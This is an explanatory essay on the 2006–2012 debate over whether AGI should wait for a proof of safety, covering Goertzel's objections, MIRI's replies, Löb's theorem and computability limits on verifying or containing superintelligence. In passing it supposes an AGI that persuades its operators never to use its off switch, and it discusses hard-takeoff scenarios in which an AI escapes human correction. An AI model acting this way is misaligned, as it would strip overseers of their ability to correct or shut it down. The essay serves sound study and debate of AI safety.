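# The argument that delaying AGI until it is provably safe raises total catastrophic risk

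## The dispute over provably Friendly AI and the case against waiting for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could keep a shop's accounts and then teach itself Portuguese to read messages from a new supplier.

From about 2006 to 2012, a small circle of researchers and futurists argued over whether anyone should build AGI before proving it safe. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research group, wanted the proof first. Its critics, above all the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, replied that nobody was likely to find one, and that waiting for it would delay the technology best able to protect humanity from engineered pathogens, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and other dangers. If they were right,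 caution about AGI could raise the total risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

The Institute began in 2000 and has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher, and he published many of his arguments on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. Dai (2010) noted in *everything-list and the Singularity* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been on the Institute's advisory board for some time and that the physicist Max Tegmark had just joined.

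Friendly AI was the Institute's term for an AI whose goals are good for humans and stay good as the system rewrites itself. An AGI design is provably Friendly if someone has shown, before building it, that it will behave well towards humans, using a mathematical or similarly rigorous argument.

The case for working out the theory before building AGI relied heavily on the idea of a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself very rapidly from roughly human level to superintelligence (far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). People who thought a hard takeoff plausible disagreed about its speed. In an earlier essay, Goertzel reported guesses ranging from minutes or hours to years. People could watch a takeoff that lasted several years and perhaps correct it, but a takeoff of an hour would leave them with whatever goals the system had at the start.

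*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) is a written exchange between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. A reader's comment beneath it summarizes the Institute's reasoning. The reader argued that in a hard takeoff, an AI quickly gains enormous power, comes to understand its own workings, and fixes its goals permanently. Unless those goals include everything that matters to humans, the reader wrote, the results of pursuing them with so much power will be horrible, and the AI has little or no chance of arriving at human values unaided. If all of this holds, engineers get one attempt at AGI and cannot make it safe by studying failures, as they did with boilers and aircraft.

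The Institute's research followed from this position. *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, an outside observer's reconstruction of the programme, has the AI itself work out what humans value, on the grounds that a potential superintelligence should do this better than any scientist. Its author admitted to guessing about that step. Goertzel argued that anyone who fully accepted the position should not work on practical AGI projects or publish theory about how to build AGI.

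### The exchange of October 2010

In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, although by his own account he directed no research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship became more limited after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the Institute's head, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

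Goertzel also thought AGI was close. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit, which the Institute hosted, that he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now counted seven years left, if people really tried. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* (10 October 2010), he asked for a team of 33 and about $5 million a year for five years. He bet that this would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general intelligence of a small child, which he could then teach and study.

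One of the first readers to comment was glad that Goertzel lacked the money, since the problem of Friendly AI remained unsolved. Another told him that humanity had to get AGI exactly right the first time or lose the future. A third argued that even if Goertzel were 99.9% sure that his critics were wrong, the remaining 0.1%, multiplied by six billion people, came to six million expected deaths. This reader concluded that going ahead without complete certainty was the moral equivalent of the Holocaust.

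Goertzel answered that the reader had treated a probability, perhaps a low one, as a certainty. It would be more sensible, he argued, to say that the builder accepts some chance of a terrible outcome because he thinks other benefits outweigh it, including protection against other sources of mass death. This correction is fair because the multiplication, though correct, includes only the deaths that AGI might cause and omits any that it might prevent.

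The same reader then argued that because a bridge designer plans for bumper-to-bumper traffic at all hours, an AGI designer should likewise assume the worst case, which is a takeoff that kills everyone. Goertzel replied that bridge designers can do this because they have a theory of bridges, which a large community developed by building and experimenting as well as calculating. Nobody had such a theory for AGI. He wanted one, and said he would not advocate launching a superintelligence without far better understanding, but he expected to gain that understanding by experimenting with toddler-level systems. He thought it "fantastically unlikely" that such a system would become superhuman before anyone noticed.

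The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggests, since both wanted a theory before anyone built a superintelligence. They disagreed about whether early experiments were safe enough to help produce that theory, and the answer depends largely on how sudden one expects a takeoff to be.

### The Scary Idea and Goertzel's verdicts

After the thread, readers emailed Goertzel asking for a full statement of his views, and on 29 October he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The Scary Idea, in his wording, is that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI carried serious risks and could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he disputed that this was "highly likely".

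Goertzel complained that he could find no clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere and had to assemble one himself from things he had heard and read. He came up with four beliefs:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would probably drift into having little or no respect for them.
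3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He conceded that together these made a sensible argument for anyone who accepted them. The economist Robin Hanson reposted a condensed version of the list in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*.

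Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced, and he was unsure whether wide intelligence brings some fellow feeling with it. His stronger objection, which he had made in the comment thread, was that nobody proposes to build a random mind. An AGI project starts from human designers trying to make something beneficial, and he saw no reason why odds calculated over all possible minds should apply to it. That seems right, but it does not settle the matter, because the designers' intentions help only if they can get most of what they intend into the machine. The fragility of value is relevant to that condition.

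Goertzel rejected the claim that human values are fragile. He wrote that they have changed over history and already take many forms, and that he thought them fairly robust. In the October thread he had added that if one removed part of the system, the rest would grow something related in its place. Yudkowsky's claim, which readers had quoted to Goertzel, was that a future missing just one important dimension of human value could be worth nothing. The two were partly discussing different things. Goertzel was describing values held by living people, who can repair them, whereas a machine with an incomplete copy might have no reason to repair it.

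He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely before some AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of where a takeoff would lead if it began from an AGI that was apparently, though not provably, friendly. That would depend on features of the system that researchers had yet to identify by experimenting with early AGIs.

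These verdicts mix disbelief with uncertainty, and the uncertainty is about the two beliefs on takeoff, on which the argument depends most. Goertzel had good grounds for saying that the Institute had not shown catastrophe to be likely, but he offered much less evidence that it was unlikely. He was much more worried that nasty people would get hold of early AGIs and use them for mass destruction.

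Muehlhauser later conceded part of the complaint. In the 2012 dialogue he acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. Goertzel described there a pattern that he said had repeated itself for years. In 2010 Anna Salamon, one of the Institute's researchers, told a Rutgers University class that a superhuman AGI created without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he pressed her for reasons she gave the argument about random minds, and when he rejected that she fell back on saying that the risk was at least not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. (This is his paraphrase from memory, and Muehlhauser sympathised on condition that he had remembered correctly.)

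Goertzel thought the retreat to a weaker claim was intellectually dishonest. Even if he was right, the weaker claim is harder to dismiss than the Scary Idea, because a modest chance of extinction might still be reason enough to wait. Refuting it requires comparing the danger of building AGI with the danger of going without it.

### The argument in five premises

Goertzel never set out that comparison as a formal argument. His essay and his replies to readers supply most of the parts, and one can arrange them as five premises:

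1. Provable safety is unattainable.
2. Demanding it would delay AGI.
3. Other technologies grow more dangerous in the meantime.
4. AGI would reduce those dangers.
5. The risk added by waiting exceeds the AGI risk removed.

If all five hold, insisting on proof makes humanity less safe overall.

Goertzel stated premise 1 as a strong doubt, not a theorem. He gave technical reasons for it, from the limits of computing power to the vagueness of "Friendliness" as a goal. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also called it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, but denied that this left only a choice between throttling AGI and plunging ahead recklessly. If there is a middle course, one can also wait for something short of proof, so the argument against waiting for proof does not answer someone who wants to wait ten years for better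 evidence. Goertzel's own plan allowed for such a wait, since he wrote that once researchers had studied early AGIs, humanity might decide either to go on to a superhuman system or to pause.

Goertzel nearly states premise 2 outright. He objected to "halting development" until people had settled philosophical questions that were probably unsolvable, and he saw that a researcher who took the Scary Idea seriously would have to stop work. Yet he also wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If so, the demand for proof might stop only the conscientious researchers who heed it, and someone else would build AGI more or less on schedule. That is a reason for careful builders to hurry, and Goertzel used it as one, but it is a different argument from the five-premise one, which works only if AGI really does come later.

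Goertzel clearly endorses premise 3. In the essay he suspected that unaided human minds might be unable to cope with the complexity and risk of the technologies people were developing. Under the funding post he added a claim about timing, which the argument also requires, that without help some other technology would probably ruin humanity well before the theorists of Friendly AI finished their work. Hardly anyone in the dispute contradicted him about the danger, though neither side quantified it. Muehlhauser listed humanity's "risky course" among the points on which he and Goertzel agreed, and one of the anonymous readers who hoped that OpenCog would fail also said he completely agreed.

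Premise 4 appears in the essay as a hope. Goertzel suspected that advanced AGI was humanity's best chance of surviving the century, because it could invent cures and new technologies and help keep nasty people from doing destructive things. One possibility he had in mind was an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race. But he also listed nasty people among the risks of early AGI. AGI that could help prevent the misuse of other technologies could itself be misused, so premise 4 has to be a claim about its net effect.

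Two terms that Goertzel did not use help explain the comparison in premise 5. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, is the one-off risk of making a change. Living in a house with faulty wiring is a state risk, since every year brings another chance of fire. Rewiring the house is a transition risk, because the owner might electrocute himself while doing it, but that danger does not accumulate while he puts the job off. It may even shrink if he spends the time learning about electricity. In Goertzel's picture, engineered pathogens and nanotechnology are the faulty wiring, and building AGI is the repair. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that waiting adds more fire risk than the owner's learning would remove from the rewiring.

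Goertzel never states premise 5 in this form and never computes it. He said the discussion came down to weighing the risk of AGI against its benefits, including its help in avoiding other existential risks, and he credited the futurist Max More with the point that the downsides of acting must be balanced against those of not acting. Neither his essay nor the thread gives a yearly probability of disaster from other technologies or an estimate of how much safer a delay would make AGI. He said he could not give the odds of a hard takeoff or of a good outcome from one. He still concluded that holding back from AGI over speculative concerns would be "an extremely bad idea", and added that it would be like killing his grandmother, referring to the people AGI might cure.

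His attack on the Scary Idea supports premise 5. If building AGI without a proof meant almost certain extinction, waiting would be better unless the other dangers were nearly as certain to kill everyone, so he had to show that extinction was less likely before any comparison could favour building. He did not say how much less likely it must be, which depends on the size of the other dangers. It also proves little that, as he pointed out, Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil rejected the Scary Idea too, because a person can think that AGI will probably not kill everyone and still think it worth a long wait to make the chance smaller.

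Goertzel had told the Institute's supporters that showing that something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. He called some of the other dangers "more definite and palpable" than a hard takeoff, but he gave no argument for how likely they were either.

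## Whether an AGI could be proved safe in advance

Goertzel's case against waiting begins with the claim that nobody could supply the proof the Singularity Institute wanted. Whether he was right depends on what the proof was meant to show, and for years neither side spelled this out. Goertzel complained about this vagueness in his essay on the Scary Idea, and pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions. He suggested that an AGI might count as "provably non-dangerous" if its safety follows from mathematical arguments plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He left open whether that party would be most of the world's scientists or the Institute itself.

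To prove, for example, that a lift never moves with its doors open, an engineer must describe mathematically both the lift's controller and whatever the controller interacts with, such as the motor and the door sensors. She must also write "never moves with its doors open" as a formula. Then she can try to derive the formula from the two descriptions. Goertzel expected trouble at each of these steps if the machine is an AGI.

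### Goertzel's objections

A proof about a program concerns an abstract computer. A physical computer carries out the program only if its parts behave as physicists expect, and Goertzel argued that physicists' understanding of natural law changes radically from time to time. The next revision might make a proof based on today's physics irrelevant. A formal proof also cannot exclude his deliberately outlandish example, in which aliens are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before swooping down to eat it.

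These points are true, and they rule out certainty that an AGI is safe. They also rule out certainty that a lift is safe, yet people still use lifts. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, a century after Einstein, because relativity makes no practical difference to a girder.

A proof about a program can miss what happens in the machine that runs it. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives the example of side-channel attacks in cryptography. A computer draws power and gives off radiation while it runs a cipher. These effects involve no new physics, but security proofs usually leave them out, and attackers have sometimes broken ciphers by analysing them. An AGI might likewise exploit some physical effect that its designers had not modelled. Better models of the hardware would reduce that danger but could not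 remove it.

Goertzel also wrote that even if someone proved that a certain kind of AGI always pursues a goal G, nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of "safety" or "Friendliness" into a mathematically precise G. People grasp human values largely through practice and empathy, and cannot put much of what they know into words. He thought an AGI would probably learn those values best by interacting with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee.

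*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reported that moral philosophers had found no satisfactory way to formalize human values. In the paper's example, a machine programmed to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted things that are easy to provide.

Yudkowsky's candidate for G was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, roughly the values that all people would share when at their best. Goertzel and Pitt illustrated its subtleties with the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's proposal would not count the desire, because it conflicts with the kind of person Jones hopes to be. Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, would drop the desire because few people share it. Goertzel admitted that his alternatives were neither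 neatly formalized nor guaranteed to succeed.

This objection is much harder to answer than the one about physics, and MIRI largely accepted it. In its 2013 post, MIRI wrote that specifying friendliness is much harder than specifying security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. A designer could try to prove something more modest, such as that the AGI never disables its own off switch. That property is easier to define but guarantees less, because an AGI could leave the switch alone and persuade its operators never to press it.

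Goertzel and Pitt saw three "possibly insurmountable" challenges to proving an AGI safe. The first was formalizing Friendliness. The second was that the proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. The third was that it was unclear whether anyone could write a proof that holds in every environment. If the proof depends on the physical environment, someone must formalize that environment too, even though the world is complex and there is no complete, consistent theory of physics.

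Not all of these challenges support premise 1, the claim that provable safety is unattainable. If the proof needs new mathematics, it will take a long time, but mathematicians may eventually produce it. The delay would make waiting more harmful, which matters for the rest of Goertzel's argument, but it would not make the proof impossible. The problem of the environment is harder to solve. A lift controller deals with a shaft and a few sensors, whereas an AGI would deal with whatever it came across, including people who react to it.

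Goertzel's last objection would apply even if these problems were solved. He very much doubted that anyone could prove that an AGI would never veer too far from its initial goal, given reasonable assumptions about physics and its surroundings. The only exceptions he allowed were imaginary designs that need impossible amounts of computing power. He had sketched one himself, called GOLEM, which is meant to let a system improve itself radically without losing its original goals. He thought it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but called it "horribly computationally inefficient". He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would have some fundamental unpredictability, and said that neuroscience, his practical design work and his theoretical work all supported this view.

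But unpredictable behaviour can still have provable limits. Nobody can reliably predict the moves of a chess program much stronger than themselves, yet a programmer can prove that every move will be legal. Goertzel's suspicion supports premise 1 only if the unpredictability extends to the system's goals. He may have believed this, but in the essay he supports it only by referring to his other work.

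One could also hope to use a design that needs too much computing power to run as a guide to one that needs less. Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated a similar point about probability theory in their 2012 dialogue. Goertzel said that the mathematical case for probability theory as the correct way to reason assumes a mind with unlimited computing power, and so does not apply to real minds. Muehlhauser answered that finite beings can approximate an ideal they cannot reach.

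Approximation works less well for proofs, because a proof about the ideal design may not hold for a version that is practical to run. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by a critic of the Institute, argues that any actual AGI would have to stray far from its "mathematically perfected origins". Designers would need a new proof about the practical version, or at least a proof of how far it can depart from the ideal.

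### Legg's attempt at an impossibility proof

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried to go further than Goertzel and prove that Friendly AI is unprovable in two 2006 blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" and "Unprovability of Friendly AI". A decade later, the blogger Artir discussed the attempt and a related result from Legg's doctoral thesis in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*.

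The thesis concerns programs that predict how a sequence of symbols will continue. Legg showed that a program able to learn a very wide range of sequences must itself be complex. He also showed that such powerful predictors exist but that mathematicians cannot discover them by analysis, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. (Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.)

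A reader of Artir's post summarized how reasoning of this kind might apply to Friendly AI. One can set it out in four steps:

1. The designers want to prove that their AI is both powerful and safe.
2. Such a proof would include a proof that the AI is powerful.
3. For Gödel's reasons, nobody can prove that a sufficiently powerful AI is powerful.
4. So nobody can prove that it is both powerful and safe.

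The reader then pointed out that safety researchers do not need to prove that the AI is powerful. They could take its power as given and try to prove that if it is powerful, then it is safe. Similarly, a car maker can test whether an engine delivers enough power and separately certify that the brakes hold. Artir thought Legg's theorem about prediction was probably sound, but even if it is, it would not rule out a proof of the conditional statement.

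According to Artir, Legg's sketch of a proof about Friendly AI turned out not to be solid. Artir still doubted that anyone would design a provably Friendly AI, and expected superintelligence to come from tinkering instead. He later added a note saying he had become more optimistic.

By 2009 Legg was making a more practical objection. In a passage quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he said the Institute appeared to trust only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system. He compared this to betting on one "highly constrained horse" and thought it would almost certainly fail. He wanted the Institute to act more like a venture capital company, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. This objection would hold even if a proof were possible in principle.

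### What the Institute wanted to prove

The Institute's researchers replied that critics had misunderstood what they hoped to prove. They wanted to prove something about what an AGI would be trying to do, in particular that it would keep its goals when it rewrote itself. They did not expect to prove that its effects on the world would be good. They gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

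Yudkowsky explained the idea in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI reproduced in its post. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that engineers can choose useful intermediate results and let a machine check the proof. If the formal system is consistent, he argued, a ten-thousand-step proof is as reliable as a ten-step one, with "no independent sources of failure". He hoped that an AI able to reason at least as well as a human mathematician could check its own rewrites this way.

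Even a small risk of failure in each rewrite accumulates when an AI modifies itself repeatedly. Suppose each rewrite has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the AI's goals. The goals then survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a thousand rewrites, that probability is about 37% if *p* is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if *p* is one in a million. Being 95% confident that *p* is that low would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the rewrites the AI would actually make. A proof covering every rewrite would avoid this accumulation of risk.

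András Kornai defended proof on similar grounds in a 2012 conference paper. *Bounding the impact of AGI* summarizes his argument that standard safety engineering can determine how much risk an AGI design may carry, and that mathematical proof is the only available tool for keeping within that limit. He also thought researchers would need automated theorem proving to make the proof checkable.

The Institute's reply answers some of Goertzel's objections better than others. A proof that an AGI's goals survive when it rewrites its own code does not need a model of the whole world, because the rewriting happens inside a computer, which is far more predictable. His doubt that an AGI can be kept close to its initial goal remains, because he was questioning what the Institute hoped to prove. His objection about Friendliness also remains, because a proof of stability would guarantee that an AGI keeps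 its goal even if its designers gave it the wrong one.

Critics could easily have taken some of Yudkowsky's wording as a promise about the outcome, though it fits the narrower aim of preserving goals. In 2008, he wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" and said that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI involved self-modifications that were provably correct, or at least provably noncatastrophic. In its 2013 post, MIRI said that its staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" and that it could find no example of Yudkowsky using that one. A year later, it added to the post several passages by him that a reader had sent in.

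The post explained why no proof could give a full guarantee, again with examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the result depended on an assumption. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message, a kind of attack the security requirements had not covered. Other researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, but the proof contained an error and the scheme was easily broken.

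MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a specification of friendliness covers everything people care about, or that a complex proof is free of mistakes. It therefore agreed with premise 1 if "provably" has its strongest meaning, complete certainty. It still thought proofs were worth having because they give researchers more confidence, and it suggested that designers might only need to verify the top control layer of an AGI.

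But the post also contained a much stronger claim, that an AGI nobody has proved correct "definitely won't work". Nothing in the post supports "definitely". The usefulness of proofs does not imply that every unproved system will fail, and Goertzel had objected to this kind of inference.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The Institute ran into a problem in logic when it tried to work out the mathematics of stable goals. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on agents that build successors, which then build their own. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, researchers call this repeating pattern "tiling", and the difficulty is how the original agent can trust later ones to keep similar goals.

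Suppose that an AI takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, since the point of a better successor is that it will find actions the original has not thought of. So the AI needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
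2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The problem is in the second step. A human mathematician may assume that whatever T proves is true, but this AI acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove that assumption within T. Löb's theorem prevents this, because T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can prove P itself. The AI would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe individually, which is what it was trying to avoid.

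The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Now add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system is consistent. The enlarged system has thus proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves P.

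The AI can get round the obstacle by using T to prove that a weaker formal system is trustworthy, then building a successor that relies on the weaker system. But that successor must use a still weaker system for its own successor. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, whereas the designers wanted the AI to improve.

Löb's theorem creates this difficulty for agents that must prove their actions safe, but other kinds of agent may escape it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected value.

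Both sides can find support in this history. Theoretical work made progress despite the obstacle, which was not the proof of impossibility a critic might have hoped for. But it took twelve years to get from the 2013 paper to basic results about idealized agents. Someone who thinks engineered pathogens will become a serious danger within a few decades could reasonably find that pace discouraging.

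### What computability theory rules out

Later researchers made a more general case for impossibility, using limits on what any algorithm can do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running them would harm humans. They based the proof on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever.

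Suppose a program runs another computation and harms humans if that computation ever stops. The program is harmful exactly when the computation stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful could also tell whether any computation stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so no perfect detector of harmful programs exists.

The result applies to a detector that must give a correct answer in every case. An AGI builder has an easier task, because they can choose which program to run. A checker could approve the programs it can prove safe and answer "don't know" for the rest. It would turn down some safe programs, but the builder would need only one that passed. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that Turing's result does not make every program unpredictable.

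They doubted that this freedom would help with superintelligence. They argued that formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check software, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. Its applications include train scheduling. A superintelligence would use a programming language able to express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. They also assumed that such a system must be able to simulate any other program.

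This is a good reason to expect verification to be very difficult, but not impossible. A general-purpose programming language can express simple, provable programs as well as intractable ones. Even a program that can run every other program may be provably harmless if it has no way to affect the outside world. The 2021 proof relies on this, since it treats the inner computation as isolated and attributes all the harm to an instruction that follows it. Without that instruction, the program can harm nobody, even though there is still no general way to tell whether it will stop.

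An AI that cannot affect the outside world is of little use, so designers need to know how much capability they must give up to get a proof. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) addresses this more directly. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and trust as the assumption that the system is safe. Under these definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot also be an AGI that always matches or exceeds human ability. There will be problems that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot, including problems in planning and in checking programs.

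The paper acknowledges that its definitions are strict and that real deployments could rely on more practical ones. A system that falls short of humans on a few specially constructed problems might still be able to cure diseases or design vaccines. It would not be an AGI in the paper's sense, but it could do much of what Goertzel wanted from one.

One objection to all these theorems is that real computers are finite, whereas Turing's result concerns machines with unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, addresses this with a theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot, arguing that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably, even over the class of all finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita also finds limits on verifying that a certified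 property persists once a system can modify itself.

An infallible method never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a practical amount of time. Builders could give up completeness and still never approve an unsafe design. They might then find that every design they could approve was too weak to be useful, but that depends on the particular designs and isn't settled by the general theorem.

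So computability theory gives premise 1 less support than it appears to. It rules out a universal safety test, which the Institute did not need. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, researchers can still use approximate methods, and in the best case can make the chance of misjudging a machine as small as they like, though never zero.

### Waiting for something short of proof

More recent proposals have mostly accepted that some uncertainty will remain. The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, comes closest to the Institute's old ambition. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification. Any guarantee is relative to the model, and can be a limit on the probability of harm. Goertzel and Pitt's worries about formalizing Friendliness and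 the environment apply to the specification and the world model. They are less serious for an AI that runs a power grid, where engineers can write down what counts as a failure, than for one that acts freely in society.

Other proposals do not require a mathematical proof. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a proof about one component, test results for another and a plan for shutting the system down. Scientists could reach a consensus, and a developer could make a convincing safety case, even if premise 1 is true.

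Premise 1 does count against anyone who demands absolute proof. If no such proof can exist, refusing to build AGI without one means never building it. A limited wait for better evidence could still be worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that more research could cut the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The wait would remove three quarters of that risk without proving anything about AGI. Whether it was justified would depend on how quickly the risk fell and on what else might go wrong in the meantime.

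One could try to close this gap by denying that partial measures help. If MIRI were right that an unproved AGI definitely won't work, only proof would reduce the risk. But if proof were also impossible, the sensible conclusion would be never to build AGI, which is the opposite of what Goertzel wanted.

Even if no AGI can be proved safe, Goertzel could not conclude that delay has no safety benefit, because he believed that partial measures help. He and Pitt proposed nine ways to make AGI more likely to be Friendly without guaranteeing it, including ethical instruction for young AGIs and stable goal systems. If such methods work, time spent developing them makes AGI safer.

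## Whether AGI would protect against nanotechnology and engineered pathogens

Goertzel's argument depends on the premise that AGI would reduce the danger from other technologies (premise 4). In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky held this view more strongly than Goertzel ever did. He wanted to build AI as fast as possible because he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity within about fifteen years. Yudkowsky had become the best-known opponent of such arguments by the time Goertzel made a similar one.

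### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

The technology Yudkowsky feared did not exist yet. The engineer Eric Drexler had described machines that would assemble objects atom by atom, and some of these assemblers might be able to copy themselves. If they copied themselves uncontrollably, they could in theory turn the living world into more assemblers, a disaster that futurists call "grey goo". States could also use assemblers to make new weapons quickly and cheaply.

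In January 1999, Yudkowsky posted *Re: Major Technologies* to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He wrote that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He thought it would most probably kill everyone, either through grey goo or by provoking a nuclear war.

That March he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it". His realistic estimates were that nanotechnological war would come before 2015 and that a self-improving AI would reach superintelligence in 2020. His earliest date for the war was 2003, and his most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006. The war came first in both cases, so he said he could not be picky about what kind of superintelligence he got.

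Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted this message and argued that Yudkowsky had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas he thought a superintelligence would have humans completely at its mercy. He wanted to delay superintelligence, almost whatever the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself, and he proposed going to Mars to wait out the war.

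Yudkowsky answered that a world with neither danger was practically impossible. He preferred a superintelligence to goo because the superintelligence might be benevolent, while the goo would certainly eat him. He concluded that people should create a powerful AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

This follows if the alternative is near-certain death, because even a small chance of a friendly superintelligence is then an improvement, but not if humanity would probably survive nanotechnology unaided. The argument therefore depended heavily on Yudkowsky's 70% estimate of disaster, and he gave little evidence for it. When Lyle Burkhead, a sceptic on the list, said the discussion seemed out of touch with reality, Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why it should not be 10%, 70% or 95%. His reply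 is a reason not to rule out a high figure, but it doesn't support any particular one. Goertzel later made much the same complaint about the Institute's case against AGI.

Yudkowsky also had less reason to worry about an AI's values than he did later. He wrote that he and another list member would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth regardless of the ideas they started from, though he acknowledged that the starting point might matter. But if intelligence leads every mind to the same values, an AI's designers have little need to specify them.

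Yudkowsky (1999) based a plan on this argument in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought this was probably the deadline for building one before nanotechnology arrived. He estimated that nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. Each estimate assumed that progress would continue at its current rate and that none of the other technologies would come first. He thought money could speed up AI enough for it to arrive before nanotechnology, but that copying minds was too far behind. He rejected enhancing human intelligence for a similar reason, telling Burkhead that he was "in a bigger hurry".

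To speed up the work, the document also proposed funding it through a new organization, the Singularity Institute, which later urged Goertzel to wait.

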